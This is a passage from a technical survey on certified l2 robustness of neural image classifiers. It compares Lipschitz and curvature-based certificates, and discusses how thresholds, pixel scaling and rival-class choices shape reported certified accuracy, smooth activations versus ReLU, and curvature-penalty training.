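### A margin with two inputs

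The margin f = tanh(x₁) − tanh(x₂) is simple enough that we can compare all the certificates with the true distance. The boundary is the line x₁ = x₂. The gradient norm is largest at the origin, where it is √2, so L is about 1.41. The Hessian is diagonal with entries tanh″(x₁) and −tanh″(x₂), so K is the maximum of |tanh″|, about 0.77.

At the point (2, −2), the margin is 1.93 and the local slope is 0.10. The crossover condition holds for K up to 1.93, so the curvature radius is clearly larger than the Lipschitz radius. The table also includes a point near the boundary and one far from it.

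| Certificate | (0.5, −0.5) | (2, −2) | (5, −5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz radius | 0.65 | 1.36 | 1.41 |
| Curvature radius | 0.67 | 2.11 | 2.28 |
| Joint radius | 0.70 | 2.16 | 2.33 |
| Dual radius √(2d*) | 0.71 | 2.23 | 2.28 |
| Distance to the dual's minimiser | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.0003 |
| True distance | 0.71 | 2.83 | 7.07 |

At (2, −2), the curvature radius is 55% larger than the Lipschitz radius, and the cap adds another 2%. The dual radius, which comes from Singla and Feizi's convex problem, uses the true margin function and is closest to the true distance. Singla and Feizi define their certificate as the distance to the dual's minimiser, which is much smaller than the Lipschitz radius here. A comparison using that distance would wrongly suggest that curvature gives a much weaker certificate than the Lipschitz bound at this input.

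Near the boundary, the slope is 79% of L, so curvature adds little, although the dual is exact there. At (5, −5), the joint radius is larger than the dual radius. The dual uses only K, and knowing the true margin's exact shape no longer helps once the margin is nearly flat over the relevant region. The Lipschitz cap still helps because the worst-case path is long enough for its slope to reach L. Both radii are valid lower bounds, so a program that computes both can report the larger one.

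None of the certificates gives a radius much larger than 2.3 for this margin, even though the boundary at (5, −5) is 7.07 away. They all use global constants, so they have to allow for the margin starting to bend sharply right next to the input.

### Adding the Hessian at the input

The next step is to use the curvature at the input itself and bound how fast that can change. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, do this with a method called HITAB. It combines three bounds on a function's values in a ball, and they name each bound after the highest derivative that it uses at the centre. For a margin, the bounds on its lowest value within distance r of the input are:

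| Order | Lowest possible margin | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroth | f − Lr | margin and L |
| First | f − gr − Kr²/2 | also the gradient at the input, and K |
| Second | f − gr − cr²/2 − Qr³/6 | also the Hessian at the input, and Q |

Here c is the absolute value of the most negative eigenvalue of the margin's Hessian at the input, or zero if no eigenvalue is negative. Q is the Lipschitz constant of the Hessian, so it limits how fast the curvature can change. The zeroth-order bound reaches zero at the Lipschitz radius, and the first-order bound reaches zero at the curvature radius. HITAB uses whichever of the three bounds is best for the given r.

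The first-order bound is at least as good as the zeroth-order one when r ≤ 2(L − g)/K, which is the crossover condition again. The second-order bound is at least as good as the first-order one when

r ≤ 3(K − c)/Q.

The Hessian therefore helps when the margin is much less curved at the input than at its most curved point, and only over short distances, because the cubic term grows quickly with distance. For the margin tanh(x), Q is 2. At x = 5, where c is almost zero, the second-order bound is better up to a distance of about 1.15. Beyond that distance the curvature bound is better, so the second-order bound certifies a radius of only 1.44, compared with 1.61 for the curvature bound.

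Capping the slope at L, as the joint certificate does, recovers the loss. At distance s, the downward curvature is at most min(K, c + Qs). Integrating this bound along the path limits the slope, which also can't exceed L. At x = 5 the resulting radius is 1.84, compared with 1.65 for the joint certificate without the Hessian. HITAB doesn't combine the bounds along the path. It also treats the gradient and the Hessian separately, as if the steepest direction and the most sharply curved one always coincided. Entesari and Fazlyab found that more exact numerical methods gained little for the extra computation.

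Bounding Q is the difficult part. Entesari and Fazlyab compute the bound layer by layer, with a rule like the one for K. One of its terms multiplies a layer's constant by the cube of the Lipschitz constant of everything before that layer, where the rule for K uses the square. A Lipschitz bound that is ten times too high can make this term a thousand times too high.

### The quadrotor test

Entesari and Fazlyab tested HITAB on reachability analysis, which bounds the set of states a controlled system can reach. The system was a simulated four-rotor drone, with its position and velocity described by six numbers. Its controller was a tanh network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each, trained to fly the drone to a target while avoiding two spherical obstacles. The task was to bound all the drone's possible positions and velocities over ten time steps, or one second of flight, from any starting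 state in a given box.

The program used branch and bound, which splits a box of states into smaller boxes until the bounds on each are accurate to a chosen tolerance. The baseline was a first-order method from *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024), which uses local curvature bounds. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Tolerance | Method | Boxes | Run time |
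|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | First-order, local | 908,000 | 320 s |
| 0.01 | HITAB | 120,000 | 109 s |
| 0.001 | First-order, local | 1,613,000 | 555 s |
| 0.001 | HITAB | 435,000 | 531 s |

At the looser tolerance, HITAB needed about an eighth as many boxes as the baseline and a third of the time. At the tighter one it still needed only about a quarter as many boxes, but the difference in run time was smaller than the variation between runs. Each box takes longer with HITAB because the program has to compute a Hessian and its largest eigenvalue. Calculated from the averages, the time per box was about 2.6 times the baseline's at the looser tolerance and 3.5 times at the tighter one.

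The smaller saving at the tighter tolerance is a little surprising, since the second-order bound should work best on small boxes. This may be because the baseline's local curvature bounds also improve as the boxes shrink, while HITAB computes L, K and Q once for the whole input space. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the Hessian from the effect of local constants.

The quadrotor result is also weak evidence about image classifiers. The controller has 6 inputs, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, and Entesari and Fazlyab report no certified radii for a classifier. The input regions were boxes, which HITAB handles partly by converting them to l2 distances. The corner of a cube is √n times as far from the centre as the middle of a face, where n is the number of inputs, so the factor is 2.4 for the quadrotor and 55 for the image. Testing l2 certificates on images would avoid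 this conversion, but would require a useful bound on Q for a much wider network and a Hessian eigenvalue for every image and rival class.

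## Thresholds and the counting of certified inputs

A certificate gives each input its own radius, but papers usually compare networks by a single percentage, the certified accuracy at some threshold. The denominator is the size of the whole test set, including misclassified inputs.

Published definitions can be ambiguous about the divisor. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) defines the measure as the proportion of correctly predicted inputs that are also provably robust, which could mean dividing by the correctly predicted inputs alone. Singla and Feizi use similar wording in their main text, but their appendix defines the measure as a fraction of all test samples. The two divisors give very different results for inaccurate networks. One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Entesari and colleagues trained classifies 5,619 of 10,000 test images correctly, and 4,716 of these have a certified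 radius of at least 36/255. That is 47% of the test set but 84% of the correctly classified images.

### From one count to a curve

Repeating the count at every threshold gives a curve that starts at the network's ordinary accuracy when the threshold is zero and never rises as the threshold increases. The area under the curve equals the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified inputs contributing zero.

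Suppose a test set has five inputs and the network misclassifies one of them. The other four each have a Lipschitz radius of 0.20, and their curvature radii are 0.10, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45.

| Threshold | Lipschitz count | Curvature count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| 36/255 (0.141) | 4/5 | 2/5 |
| 72/255 (0.282) | 0/5 | 2/5 |
| 108/255 (0.424) | 0/5 | 2/5 |
| 0.50 | 0/5 | 0/5 |

A paper that used only the 36/255 threshold would report that the Lipschitz certificate covers twice as many inputs as the curvature certificate. At 72/255, the Lipschitz certificate covers none, while the curvature certificate still covers two. The mean radius is 0.16 for the Lipschitz certificate and 0.22 for the curvature certificate. A program that kept the larger radius for each input would certify 4/5 of the inputs at 36/255 and 2/5 at 72/255, the same as the better method at each threshold.

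Such reversals also happen with real networks, and in either direction. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network that Entesari and colleagues trained with a curvature penalty has higher certified accuracy than a 1-Lipschitz SLL network at a radius of 36/255 (49.5% versus 45.0%) but lower certified accuracy at 72/255 (33.4% versus 35.0%).

Certified accuracy at a single threshold can also exaggerate a small difference in certified radii or hide a large one. Singla and Feizi trained two-layer MNIST networks in the standard way and measured certified accuracy at radius 0.5. The sigmoid network had a mean certified radius of 0.485 and a certified accuracy of 54.17%. The tanh network's mean radius was only 17% smaller, but its certified accuracy was 14.42%, because many of its radii fell just short of 0.5. Their three-layer and four-layer sigmoid networks both had a certified accuracy of 0.00%, although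 the mean radius was 0.069 for one and 0.0045 for the other.

The mean radius and the count can move in opposite directions. When Singla and Feizi raised the curvature penalty on a four-layer sigmoid network from 0.01 to 0.05, the mean radius rose from 1.05 to 1.36 while certified accuracy at 0.5 fell from 89.61% to 87.09%. The stronger penalty made the network misclassify more images, and the mean excludes misclassified images.

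Certified accuracies at two thresholds belong to the same curve only if they come from the same network. Singla and Feizi trained separate networks for thresholds of 0.5 and 1.58, so their results at these thresholds belong to different curves. For three-layer networks trained with a penalty of 0.01, certified accuracy was 94.44% at 0.5 and 14.21% at 1.58. Some of that drop may come from the change in training.

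### The thresholds in use

Singla and Feizi use thresholds of 0.5 and 1.58 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, Entesari and colleagues use 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, and *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* uses 36/255 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues report smoothing results at radii including 0.5, and the radii in the LipNeXt results include 1.

These numbers are hard to compare directly because the images differ in size. The table shows how much each pixel value could change if the attacker spread the whole distance evenly over the image. It assumes that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that ImageNet images have the usual 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels.

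| Data set | Threshold | Change per pixel value, in steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| MNIST | 1.58 | 14.4 |
| CIFAR | 36/255 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR | 72/255 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR | 108/255 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 0.66 |

By this measure, a radius of 1 on ImageNet is about as demanding as 36/255 on CIFAR, and both MNIST thresholds are much larger. An attacker can also concentrate the change in a few pixels. A distance of 1.58 is enough to turn two MNIST pixels from black to white and a third about 70% of the way, while 36/255 is enough to change a single CIFAR pixel value by 36 of 255 steps.

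The origin of 1.58 and 36/255 is less clear. Singla and Feizi use 1.58 to compare their method with one that Wong and colleagues published in 2018, which suggests that the threshold came from that earlier work, but they don't explain it. Entesari and colleagues don't explain 36/255 either. Both values fit the formula ε√(N/π), where N is the number of pixels and ε is a limit on the change to each pixel. With 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 1.58. With 1,024 pixels and ε = 2/255, it gives 36.1/255. Both limits are common in research on attacks that restrict each pixel separately, so the l2 thresholds may derive from them, but this inference rests on the numerical match and isn't documented.

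### Pixel scaling

A certified radius can be interpreted only if the scale of the pixel values is known. Multiplying every pixel value by s also multiplies the distances between images by s. This divides the Lipschitz constant L by s and the curvature constant K by s², so both certified radii grow by a factor of s, although the network is no more robust.

Many programs subtract a mean from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation before passing the image to the network. If the standard deviation is 0.25, distances become four times as large. A certified radius of 0.141 (36/255) in the new units is then only 0.035 (about 9/255) on the original scale.

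If each colour channel has its own standard deviation, a ball in the new units is stretched by different amounts in different directions on the original scale. Multiplying the certified radius by the smallest standard deviation gives a valid radius on the original scale. Alternatively, the program can treat the rescaling as the network's first layer and include it in the bounds on L and K.

Thresholds written as fractions of 255 imply that pixel values run from 0 to 1, but some papers, including the one by Entesari and colleagues, don't state this scale.

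### Which rival classes to check

Singla and Feizi usually check only the runner-up class. That would be enough for a Lipschitz certificate that divides every margin by the same constant, since the runner-up would then have the smallest certified radius. With a curvature certificate, another class may have a smaller radius, because g and K differ between rival classes.

Suppose the runner-up has f = 1, g = 0.5 and K = 2, and another rival has f = 1.5, g = 2 and K = 10. The closed formula gives a radius of 0.78 against the runner-up and 0.38 against the other. At a threshold of 0.5, a program that checks only the runner-up would count this input, but one that checks every class would not. Checking fewer rivals can therefore raise the count but never lower it.

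The size of the effect in Singla and Feizi's experiments is unknown. They calculated mean certificates against the runner-up class, a random class and the least likely class, and the mean against the runner-up was the smallest for every network they tested. For a two-layer sigmoid network with curvature regularisation and adversarial training, the means were 1.55, 2.00 and 2.41 respectively. The nearest boundary is therefore probably the one with the runner-up for most images, but the averages don't show how many exceptions there are.

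The paper discloses this choice and adjusts for it in one comparison. Randomized smoothing normally protects against every class, so the paper changes it to a two-way vote between the correct class and a single rival. It describes no similar adjustment for the two earlier certified training methods in its main tables. If the accuracies of those methods cover all nine rivals, the comparison favours the curvature certificate.

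The computation needed to check every rival grows with the number of classes. On CIFAR-100 each image has 99 rivals, and the method in *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* solves an optimisation problem for each rival it checks. Checking only the ten rivals with the largest logits would save about 90% of that work, but the result would be a full certificate only if another method ruled out the remaining 89. The Lipschitz radius can often rule them out with little computation, since a rival needs no further check if its f/L reaches the threshold.

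### How many images the count covers

Singla and Feizi write in their experiments section that they compute certificates over 150 randomly chosen, correctly classified images. If their certified accuracies came from this sample, a figure near 70% would have a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/150), or about 3.7 percentage points, and many of the differences between methods would be too small to trust.

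The appendix links the 150 images to the mean certificates, both for the paper's own method and for an earlier one, CROWN. The accuracies almost certainly come from the full test set of 10,000 images, because the paper reports 69.79% and the closest values possible with 150 images are 69.33% and 70.00%. The larger sample reduces the standard error to about 0.5 percentage points.

The mean certificates are less precise. For the two-layer sigmoid network with standard training, one table gives a mean of 0.485 and another gives 0.501, though both tables give a certified accuracy of 54.17%. Different samples of 150 images could explain the difference in means. The main text gives the same mean, 1.078, for a three-layer network with and without adversarial training. The appendix gives 1.241 for the adversarially trained network, so the repeated figure is probably a copying error.

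Neither standard error includes the variation between training runs. Two networks with the same design can differ in certified accuracy because they started from different random weights. Entesari and colleagues average their CIFAR-10 results over two runs, which is too few to estimate this variation well.

### Solver tolerance

Singla and Feizi's certificate can be unsound if its solver stops too early. For each multiplier η, their program ends the inner minimisation when the gradient of ½‖x′ − x‖² + ηf(x′) has norm below 0.00001, or after 20 steps. It tries up to 30 values of η, so one certificate can take 600 gradient calculations.

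If the program meets the tolerance, the effect on the count is usually negligible. The expression curves upwards by at least 1 − ηK in every direction, so the program's answer lies within 0.00001/(1 − ηK) of the true minimiser. When η is 90% of its maximum, 1/K, this distance is at most 0.0001, which matters only for inputs whose radius is almost exactly at the threshold.

The limit of 20 steps could matter more. In the worst case, each step multiplies the remaining error by 2ηK/(1 + ηK). When η is half its maximum, this factor is 0.67, and 20 steps leave 0.03% of the initial error. When η is 90% of its maximum, the factor is 0.95, and 20 steps leave 34%. The program starts each minimisation where the previous one ended, which should reduce the error considerably. We therefore can't conclude from these figures that any published count is wrong.

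A program can make the certificate sound wherever the solver stops. If η is strictly below 1/K, the true minimum is at least the current value minus ‖v‖²/(2(1 − ηK)), where v is the gradient at the stopping point. Computing the radius from this lower bound instead of the current value removes any overestimate.

### Layers that are only approximately 1-Lipschitz

Certificates for 1-Lipschitz networks have a similar problem when a program only approximates the orthogonal layers. For example, the exponential series I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + ⋯ gives an orthogonal matrix if Aᵀ = −A, but a program has to stop after a finite number of terms.

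Suppose the exponential of a 2 × 2 matrix A is a rotation by 1 radian. If the program cuts off the exponential's series after the A² term, the layer lengthens every vector by 12%. If it cuts off the series after the A⁵ term, the layer lengthens vectors by only 0.09%, but 40 such layers in a row could lengthen them by 3.7%. A certified radius of 0.145 would then be only 0.140, which is below 36/255 (about 0.141). Dividing every radius by a valid upper bound on the network's actual Lipschitz constant corrects this error.

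LipNeXt also uses a truncated series, but only to update matrices that are already orthogonal. The updates are small, so the truncation errors are too. For the smallest updates, the program stops after the A² term, which lengthens a vector by at most about two parts in ten million per update. After each pass through the training data, the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one, so the errors don't build up from one pass to the next.

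### Attack certificates

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every change within the threshold. Attacks give an upper bound. A standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the input in a direction that raises the loss and moves it back into the allowed ball whenever it leaves.

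The lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy can be far apart. Singla and Feizi's four-layer sigmoid network with standard training had a certified accuracy of 0.00% at radius 0.5 and an accuracy of 83.27% under PGD, so its true robust accuracy could be almost anywhere in between. For a two-layer network trained with their own method, the figures were 95.59% and 96.28%, although the certified figure covers only the runner-up class.

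Attack certificates, which prove that a misclassified input exists within a certain distance, give another upper bound on robust accuracy. Entesari and colleagues found 808 of them on their six-layer CIFAR-10 network, which has an ordinary accuracy of 56.19%. Of these, 645 had a radius of at most 36/255, or 6.45% of the test set, so robust accuracy at 36/255 is at most 49.74%. The curvature certificates give a lower bound of 47.16%, leaving 258 images undecided.

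Entesari and colleagues say this range contains the actual certified accuracy, regardless of the certification method. More precisely, it contains the robust accuracy, since a looser method could certify fewer than 47.16% of the images. The caption of their illustration misprints the radius as 36/25.5, but the text uses 36/255.

The reported accuracy under PGD is 48.46%. Every successful attack proves that a misclassified input exists, so this is a tighter upper bound than 49.74% and leaves at most 130 images undecided. Attack certificates could lower the bound further only if they cover some images on which PGD failed. Their main advantage is speed, because they need only one gradient per rival class.

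An attack certificate also doesn't guarantee that the misclassified input is a valid image. The formula moves the input in a straight line along the gradient, which may take some pixel values below 0 or above 1. The lower bound of 47.16% still holds if the attacker has to stay within the valid range, because that restriction only reduces the number of possible attacks. The upper bound of 49.74% might not hold, because it may depend on attacks that leave the range.

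On a 1-Lipschitz CIFAR-10 network, Entesari and colleagues found attack certificates for only about 150 of roughly 5,000 correctly classified images, all with radii below 0.07. An attack certificate's radius cannot exceed g/K, because beyond that distance the curvature bound allows the margin to rise again. Networks with small gradients can therefore have attack certificates only for inputs very close to the boundary, unless K is also small.

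## Smooth activations and low-curvature training as conditions for a useful guarantee

A curvature certificate needs a finite K, and it certifies a useful radius only if K is also small. Whether K is finite depends on the activation function, and its size depends mostly on training.

### The jump in ReLU's slope

ReLU has no finite curvature bound K, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. For any h > 0, the slopes at −h and h differ by 1 over a distance of 2h, so K must be at least 1/(2h), which grows without limit as h shrinks. The gradient of a ReLU network's margin has similar jumps wherever a neuron switches on or off, except in special cases where jumps cancel. MaxMin, the sorting activation common in 1-Lipschitz networks, has the same problem, because the slope of the larger of two values jumps where the two are equal.

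The curvature radius shrinks to zero as K grows. With a global K, a single kink anywhere in the input space therefore makes the radius zero for every input.

### Constants for smooth activations

Singla and Feizi work out the largest slope and the largest second derivative for three smooth activations. The last row of the table adds ELU with its scale parameter set to 1.

| Activation | Largest slope | Fastest change of slope |
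|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 1 | 0.25 |
| Sigmoid | 0.25 | 0.096 |
| Tanh | 1 | 0.77 |
| ELU, scale 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first three rows can all be derived from the sigmoid, whose value S lies between 0 and 1. The slope of softplus is S. Its second derivative, which is also the slope of the sigmoid, is S(1 − S) and peaks at ¼ when S is ½. The second derivative of the sigmoid is S(1 − S)(1 − 2S), which peaks at about 0.096 when S is about 0.21. Tanh is the sigmoid with its input doubled, its output doubled and 1 subtracted. The two doublings multiply the maximum slope by 4, to 1, and the maximum second derivative by 8, to about 0.77.

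The sigmoid's small constants do not by themselves make the curvature bound K smaller. Any tanh network can be rewritten as a sigmoid network with larger weights, and Singla and Feizi's formula gives the same K for both because the larger weights exactly offset the smaller constants. Their trained sigmoid networks did have smaller curvature bounds than their tanh networks, probably because training started both with weights of similar size.

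### Sharpening softplus

Replacing each ReLU with a sharp softplus, log(1 + e^(bx))/b, gives a ReLU network a finite K. As b grows, the softplus approaches ReLU and its largest slope stays at 1, but its largest second derivative, b/4, grows without bound.

| b | Largest gap to ReLU | Largest second derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.0069 | 25 |

A network's curvature bound K is proportional to the activation's largest second derivative, so with fixed weights it also grows in proportion to b. For large K, the curvature radius shrinks roughly as 1/√K, so at b = 100 it can be as little as a tenth of its value at b = 1.

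Every smooth approximation of ReLU has this trade-off. If a function stays within δ of ReLU everywhere, comparing its values at −8δ, 0 and 8δ shows that its slope must change at a rate of at least 1/(16δ) somewhere. It is therefore better to train from the start with an activation whose slope changes slowly than to imitate ReLU closely.

### ELU

For negative inputs, ELU equals a(eˣ − 1), where a is the scale parameter. Its slope is a just to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so K is finite only when a = 1. SELU, a popular variant with fixed constants, has a slope of about 1.76 just to the left of zero and 1.05 to the right, so its K is not finite either. Another variant, CELU, divides the input by a inside the exponential, which makes the slope continuous for every positive a and gives a curvature constant of 1/a.

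Even with a = 1, ELU's second derivative jumps from 1 to 0 at zero. The closed formula still holds, because Entesari and colleagues derive it without second derivatives. The dual certificate also holds, because its expression is convex whenever the gradient has Lipschitz constant K. ELU is unsuitable only for methods that also bound how fast the Hessian changes, such as HITAB's second-order bound.

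### Certificates for networks with kinks

A ReLU network is exactly linear in any ball that contains no kink. Its curvature there is zero, so the certified radius is the smaller of f/g and the ball's radius. Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, describes a method by Croce and colleagues that uses this principle and trains the network to have larger linear regions. But every neuron adds kinks, and the nearest one may be very close to the input.

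Singla and Feizi handle kinks differently in networks with one hidden layer. Within a ball of radius ρ around the input, the program can compute the exact range of each neuron's input. It then bounds the ReLU over that range between two quadratic functions. For the range −1 to 1, the upper one is (z + 1)²/4. At the kink, where ReLU is zero, this quadratic is 0.25, while a straight line through the same endpoints would be 0.5.

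The program then adds up the neurons' bounds, using the lower bound where a neuron's weight in the margin is positive and the upper bound where it is negative. The result is a quadratic function of the input that never exceeds the true margin inside the ball. Finding the nearest point where a quadratic function is zero is one of the few non-convex problems that a program can solve exactly. If that point is at least ρ away, ρ is a certified radius.

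The program searches for the best ρ by bisection. The published description raises ρ when the nearest zero is closer than ρ and lowers it when the zero is further away. These updates are the wrong way round, probably because of a slip in the text.

On a two-layer ReLU network trained on MNIST in the standard way, the quadratic method certified a mean radius of 0.592 against the runner-up class, compared with 0.501 for CROWN, an earlier method that encloses each activation between two straight lines. The quadratic method took 2.3 seconds per image and CROWN took 0.14, although the times aren't strictly comparable because the two programs processed images differently. On a sigmoid network of the same size, the curvature certificate gave a mean radius of only 0.485, so a smooth activation brought no benefit at this depth without special training. The quadratic method doesn't extend directly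 to deeper networks, because the inputs to later neurons are no longer linear in the image.

Randomized smoothing removes kinks at any depth. Let c(x) be 1 where the underlying classifier chooses a given class and 0 elsewhere, and let p(x) be the average of c over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. In any direction, the second derivative of p is the average of

c · (z² − 1)/σ²,

where z is the noise in that direction, measured in units of σ. Since c is never negative and never exceeds 1, the z² part contributes between 0 and 1/σ², and the other part contributes between −1/σ² and 0. The curvature constant of p is therefore at most 1/σ², even if the underlying classifier jumps from one class to another. This is Singla and Feizi's result. A closer calculation lowers the constant to about 0.48/σ², which is the value when c is 1 exactly where z² exceeds 1.

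The result is more useful for relating the two theories than for certifying inputs. In a two-way vote the margin p − ½ is at most ½, so with K = 1/σ² the curvature radius is at most σ, or 1.44σ with the sharper constant. The usual smoothing radius, σΦ⁻¹(p), exceeds σ once p is above 84% and keeps growing as p rises.

A curvature certificate for the smoothed classifier would also need the slope of p, which a program can only estimate by sampling. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that making several estimates reduces the risk of error allowed for each. If a radius depends on the vote shares of all ten classes and the total risk must stay below 0.1%, the standard correction allows each estimate a risk of only 0.01%. The paper also gives a counterexample to earlier methods that divided the risk between only the top two classes.

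### Piecewise linearity and Lipschitz certificates

ReLU and MaxMin networks are piecewise linear, with kinks where the pieces meet. A Lipschitz certificate doesn't need a finite curvature bound K, but Leino argues that piecewise linearity limits it too.

In his example, the decision boundary in the plane has a right-angled corner. One class occupies the quadrant where both coordinates are negative, and the other class occupies the rest. The points outside the corner at distance ε from it form a quarter circle. A simple network with this boundary has the margin max(x₁, x₂). This margin has Lipschitz constant 1, so the certified radius equals ε along the line max(x₁, x₂) = ε, which has a square corner. The points between the quarter circle and the square corner are more than ε from the boundary, but their certified radius is less than ε. They make up about 21% of the square with side ε.

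The share of volume that the certificate misses grows with dimension if more flat pieces meet at the corner. With ten perpendicular pieces, it misses 99.75% of the corresponding ten-dimensional cube. The cube's far corner has no certificate at radius ε, even though it is √10 times ε from the boundary. These missed regions matter only if real images lie in them.

Leino proves two theorems about what he calls completeness. A certification method is complete for a class of functions if, for every decision boundary the class can produce, at least one function in the class has that boundary and allows the method to certify exactly the robust points. The definition therefore allows the most convenient margin function to be used for each boundary. Leino also assumes that the exact Lipschitz constant is available to the program.

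The first theorem is that a method can't be complete for piecewise-linear networks if its certified regions on them have piecewise-linear edges. The corner example proves this, because a finite number of straight edges can't form an arc. The theorem covers Lipschitz certificates, because the edge of their certified region is a level curve of the margin. Leino shows separately that certificates based on exact local Lipschitz constants are also incomplete.

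The second theorem is that Lipschitz certificates are complete for the class of all Lipschitz functions. Any boundary can be represented by a function whose logit for the predicted class is the distance to the boundary and whose other logits are zero. The margin then equals the distance and has Lipschitz constant 1, so f/L is exact everywhere.

Both theorems allow a piecewise-linear network to certify well if it has enough neurons, because it can then approximate an arc as closely as required. Leino illustrated the need for larger networks by training MaxMin networks on artificial data placed around the corner. Two hidden neurons are enough to produce an ideal boundary, but a network with 20 failed to certify many points, and only the network with 200 certified nearly all of them. The smaller networks partly avoided the problem by learning a blunter corner, which suggests that in practice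 the limitation may appear as lower accuracy instead of missing certificates. Leino also expects extra neurons to round the margin only near training images, so certificates may still fail near test images.

The experiment included no smooth networks, so it shows that kinks have a drawback but not that smooth activations would avoid it. The second theorem doesn't settle this either, because it covers all Lipschitz functions, and a network with softplus or tanh activations can only approximate the ideal function.

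The theorems also give no support to curvature certificates. Outside the corner, the ideal margin is the distance to the corner point, √(x₁² + x₂²). Its level curves are circles that shrink toward the corner, so their curvature grows without limit. Inside the corner, the ideal margin is the distance to the nearer edge, which has a kink. The best possible function for a Lipschitz certificate therefore has no finite K. Leino's argument requires level curves that can bend, which is a weaker condition than a limit on how sharply they bend.

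He proposes new activations that are both smooth and preserve the gradient's length. These requirements conflict if taken strictly. An activation that acts on each neuron separately preserves the gradient's length only if its slope is always 1 or −1. A continuous slope can't switch between those values, so the activation has to be a straight line. Acting on groups of neurons doesn't help, since a smooth map from a space to itself that preserves all lengths is a rotation or reflection, possibly with a shift. A smooth activation can nearly preserve the gradient's length by changing slope only within a narrow band, but a narrower band means a larger K.

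### Smooth networks that certify nothing

A finite K can still be far too large to be useful. Singla and Feizi trained sigmoid networks on MNIST in three ways and measured certified accuracy at radius 0.5 against the runner-up class. One method adds a term to the training loss that penalizes a large curvature bound. Another, curvature-based robust training (CRT), combines this penalty with adversarial training.

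| Layers | Standard training | Penalty only | CRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.17% | 83.53% | 95.59% |
| 3 | 0.00% | 88.33% | 94.99% |
| 4 | 0.00% | 89.61% | 93.41% |

All nine networks have smooth activations and a finite K, yet the two deeper ones with standard training have no certified images at all. The penalty alone brings certified accuracy close to 90% and lowers ordinary accuracy by between 0.3 and 1.0 percentage points. With CRT, ordinary accuracy is 98.57%, 98.23% and 97.83%. (The main table in the paper prints 97.23% for three layers, but two tables in the appendix give 98.23%.)

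The zeros occur because K is large. Certifying a radius of 0.5 requires a margin of at least K × 0.5²/2, or K/8, even where the slope is zero. The table shows this minimum margin for networks trained with CRT, with and without the penalty.

| Layers | K, no penalty | Margin needed | K, penalty 0.01 | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72 | 9 | 5.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3,295 | 412 | 8.7 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 343,582 | 42,948 | 10.2 | 1.3 |

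Singla and Feizi report the distance to the dual's minimiser as the certified radius, but the same calculation could often certify a larger one. Correcting this would enlarge many of their radii, but it could hardly produce a useful guarantee for a network that needs a margin in the hundreds or thousands.

CROWN does better on these unregularised deep networks because its linear bounds only have to hold near the input. The table compares mean certified radii over a sample of 150 images.

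| Layers | Training | CROWN | Curvature certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Standard | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 2 | Penalty | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| 3 | Standard | 0.25 | 0.069 |
| 3 | Penalty | 0.40 | 1.08 |
| 4 | Standard | 0.20 | 0.0045 |
| 4 | Penalty | 0.41 | 1.05 |

On the four-layer network with standard training, CROWN's mean certified radius is 43 times the curvature certificate's. With the curvature penalty, the curvature certificate's mean radius is 2.6 times CROWN's. The penalty also roughly doubles CROWN's radius, so the network itself may have become more robust, but most of the curvature certificate's improvement comes from a curvature bound that is now small enough to give a useful radius.

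### Penalising the curvature bound

For a training image with correct class y and rival class t, the loss is

cross-entropy + γK(y, t),

where γ sets the strength of the penalty and K(y, t) is the curvature bound for that margin. The program computes K from the weights using only absolute values, matrix products and spectral norms. It can therefore work out how K changes with each weight and reduce K by gradient descent.

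The spectral norm was the only one of these operations whose gradient standard software lacked at the time. Suppose v is the unit vector that the weight matrix W stretches most, and u is the unit vector in the direction of Wv, so that Wv = ‖W‖u. The gradient of ‖W‖ is then uvᵀ, so a penalty on the norm acts only on the direction that W stretches most. For a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, uvᵀ has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. A gradient step of 0.1 on the norm lowers the doubling factor from 2 to 1.9 and leaves the factor of ½ unchanged.

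Power iteration finds u and v. Weights change little in one training step, so the program starts from the previous step's vectors and runs one iteration. The estimated norm may be slightly too low, but this is harmless during training.

A network can lower K, and so the penalty, just by shrinking its outputs, which doesn't enlarge any certified radius. The cross-entropy term discourages this because smaller logits mean less confident predictions and a higher loss. Part of the fall in K from 343,582 to 10.2 may still come from smaller outputs, so the rise in certified accuracy is better evidence that the penalty works.

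The best penalty weight γ depends on the radius. At radius 0.5, raising γ from 0.01 to 0.07 lowered the certified accuracy of a four-layer sigmoid network trained with CRT from 93.41% to 90.67%. At radius 1.58, a larger γ greatly improved the certified accuracy of a four-layer softplus network.

| γ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy at 1.58 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97.80% | 6.25% |
| 0.03 | 97.09% | 29.64% |
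| 0.05 | 96.33% | 44.44% |
| 0.07 | 95.60% | 53.19% |

Certified accuracy was still rising at the largest γ in the table, so an even stronger penalty might have certified more.

### Training on the worst point in the ball

CRT replaces each training image x₀ with the worst nearby point that the curvature method can find. For each image the program does the following:

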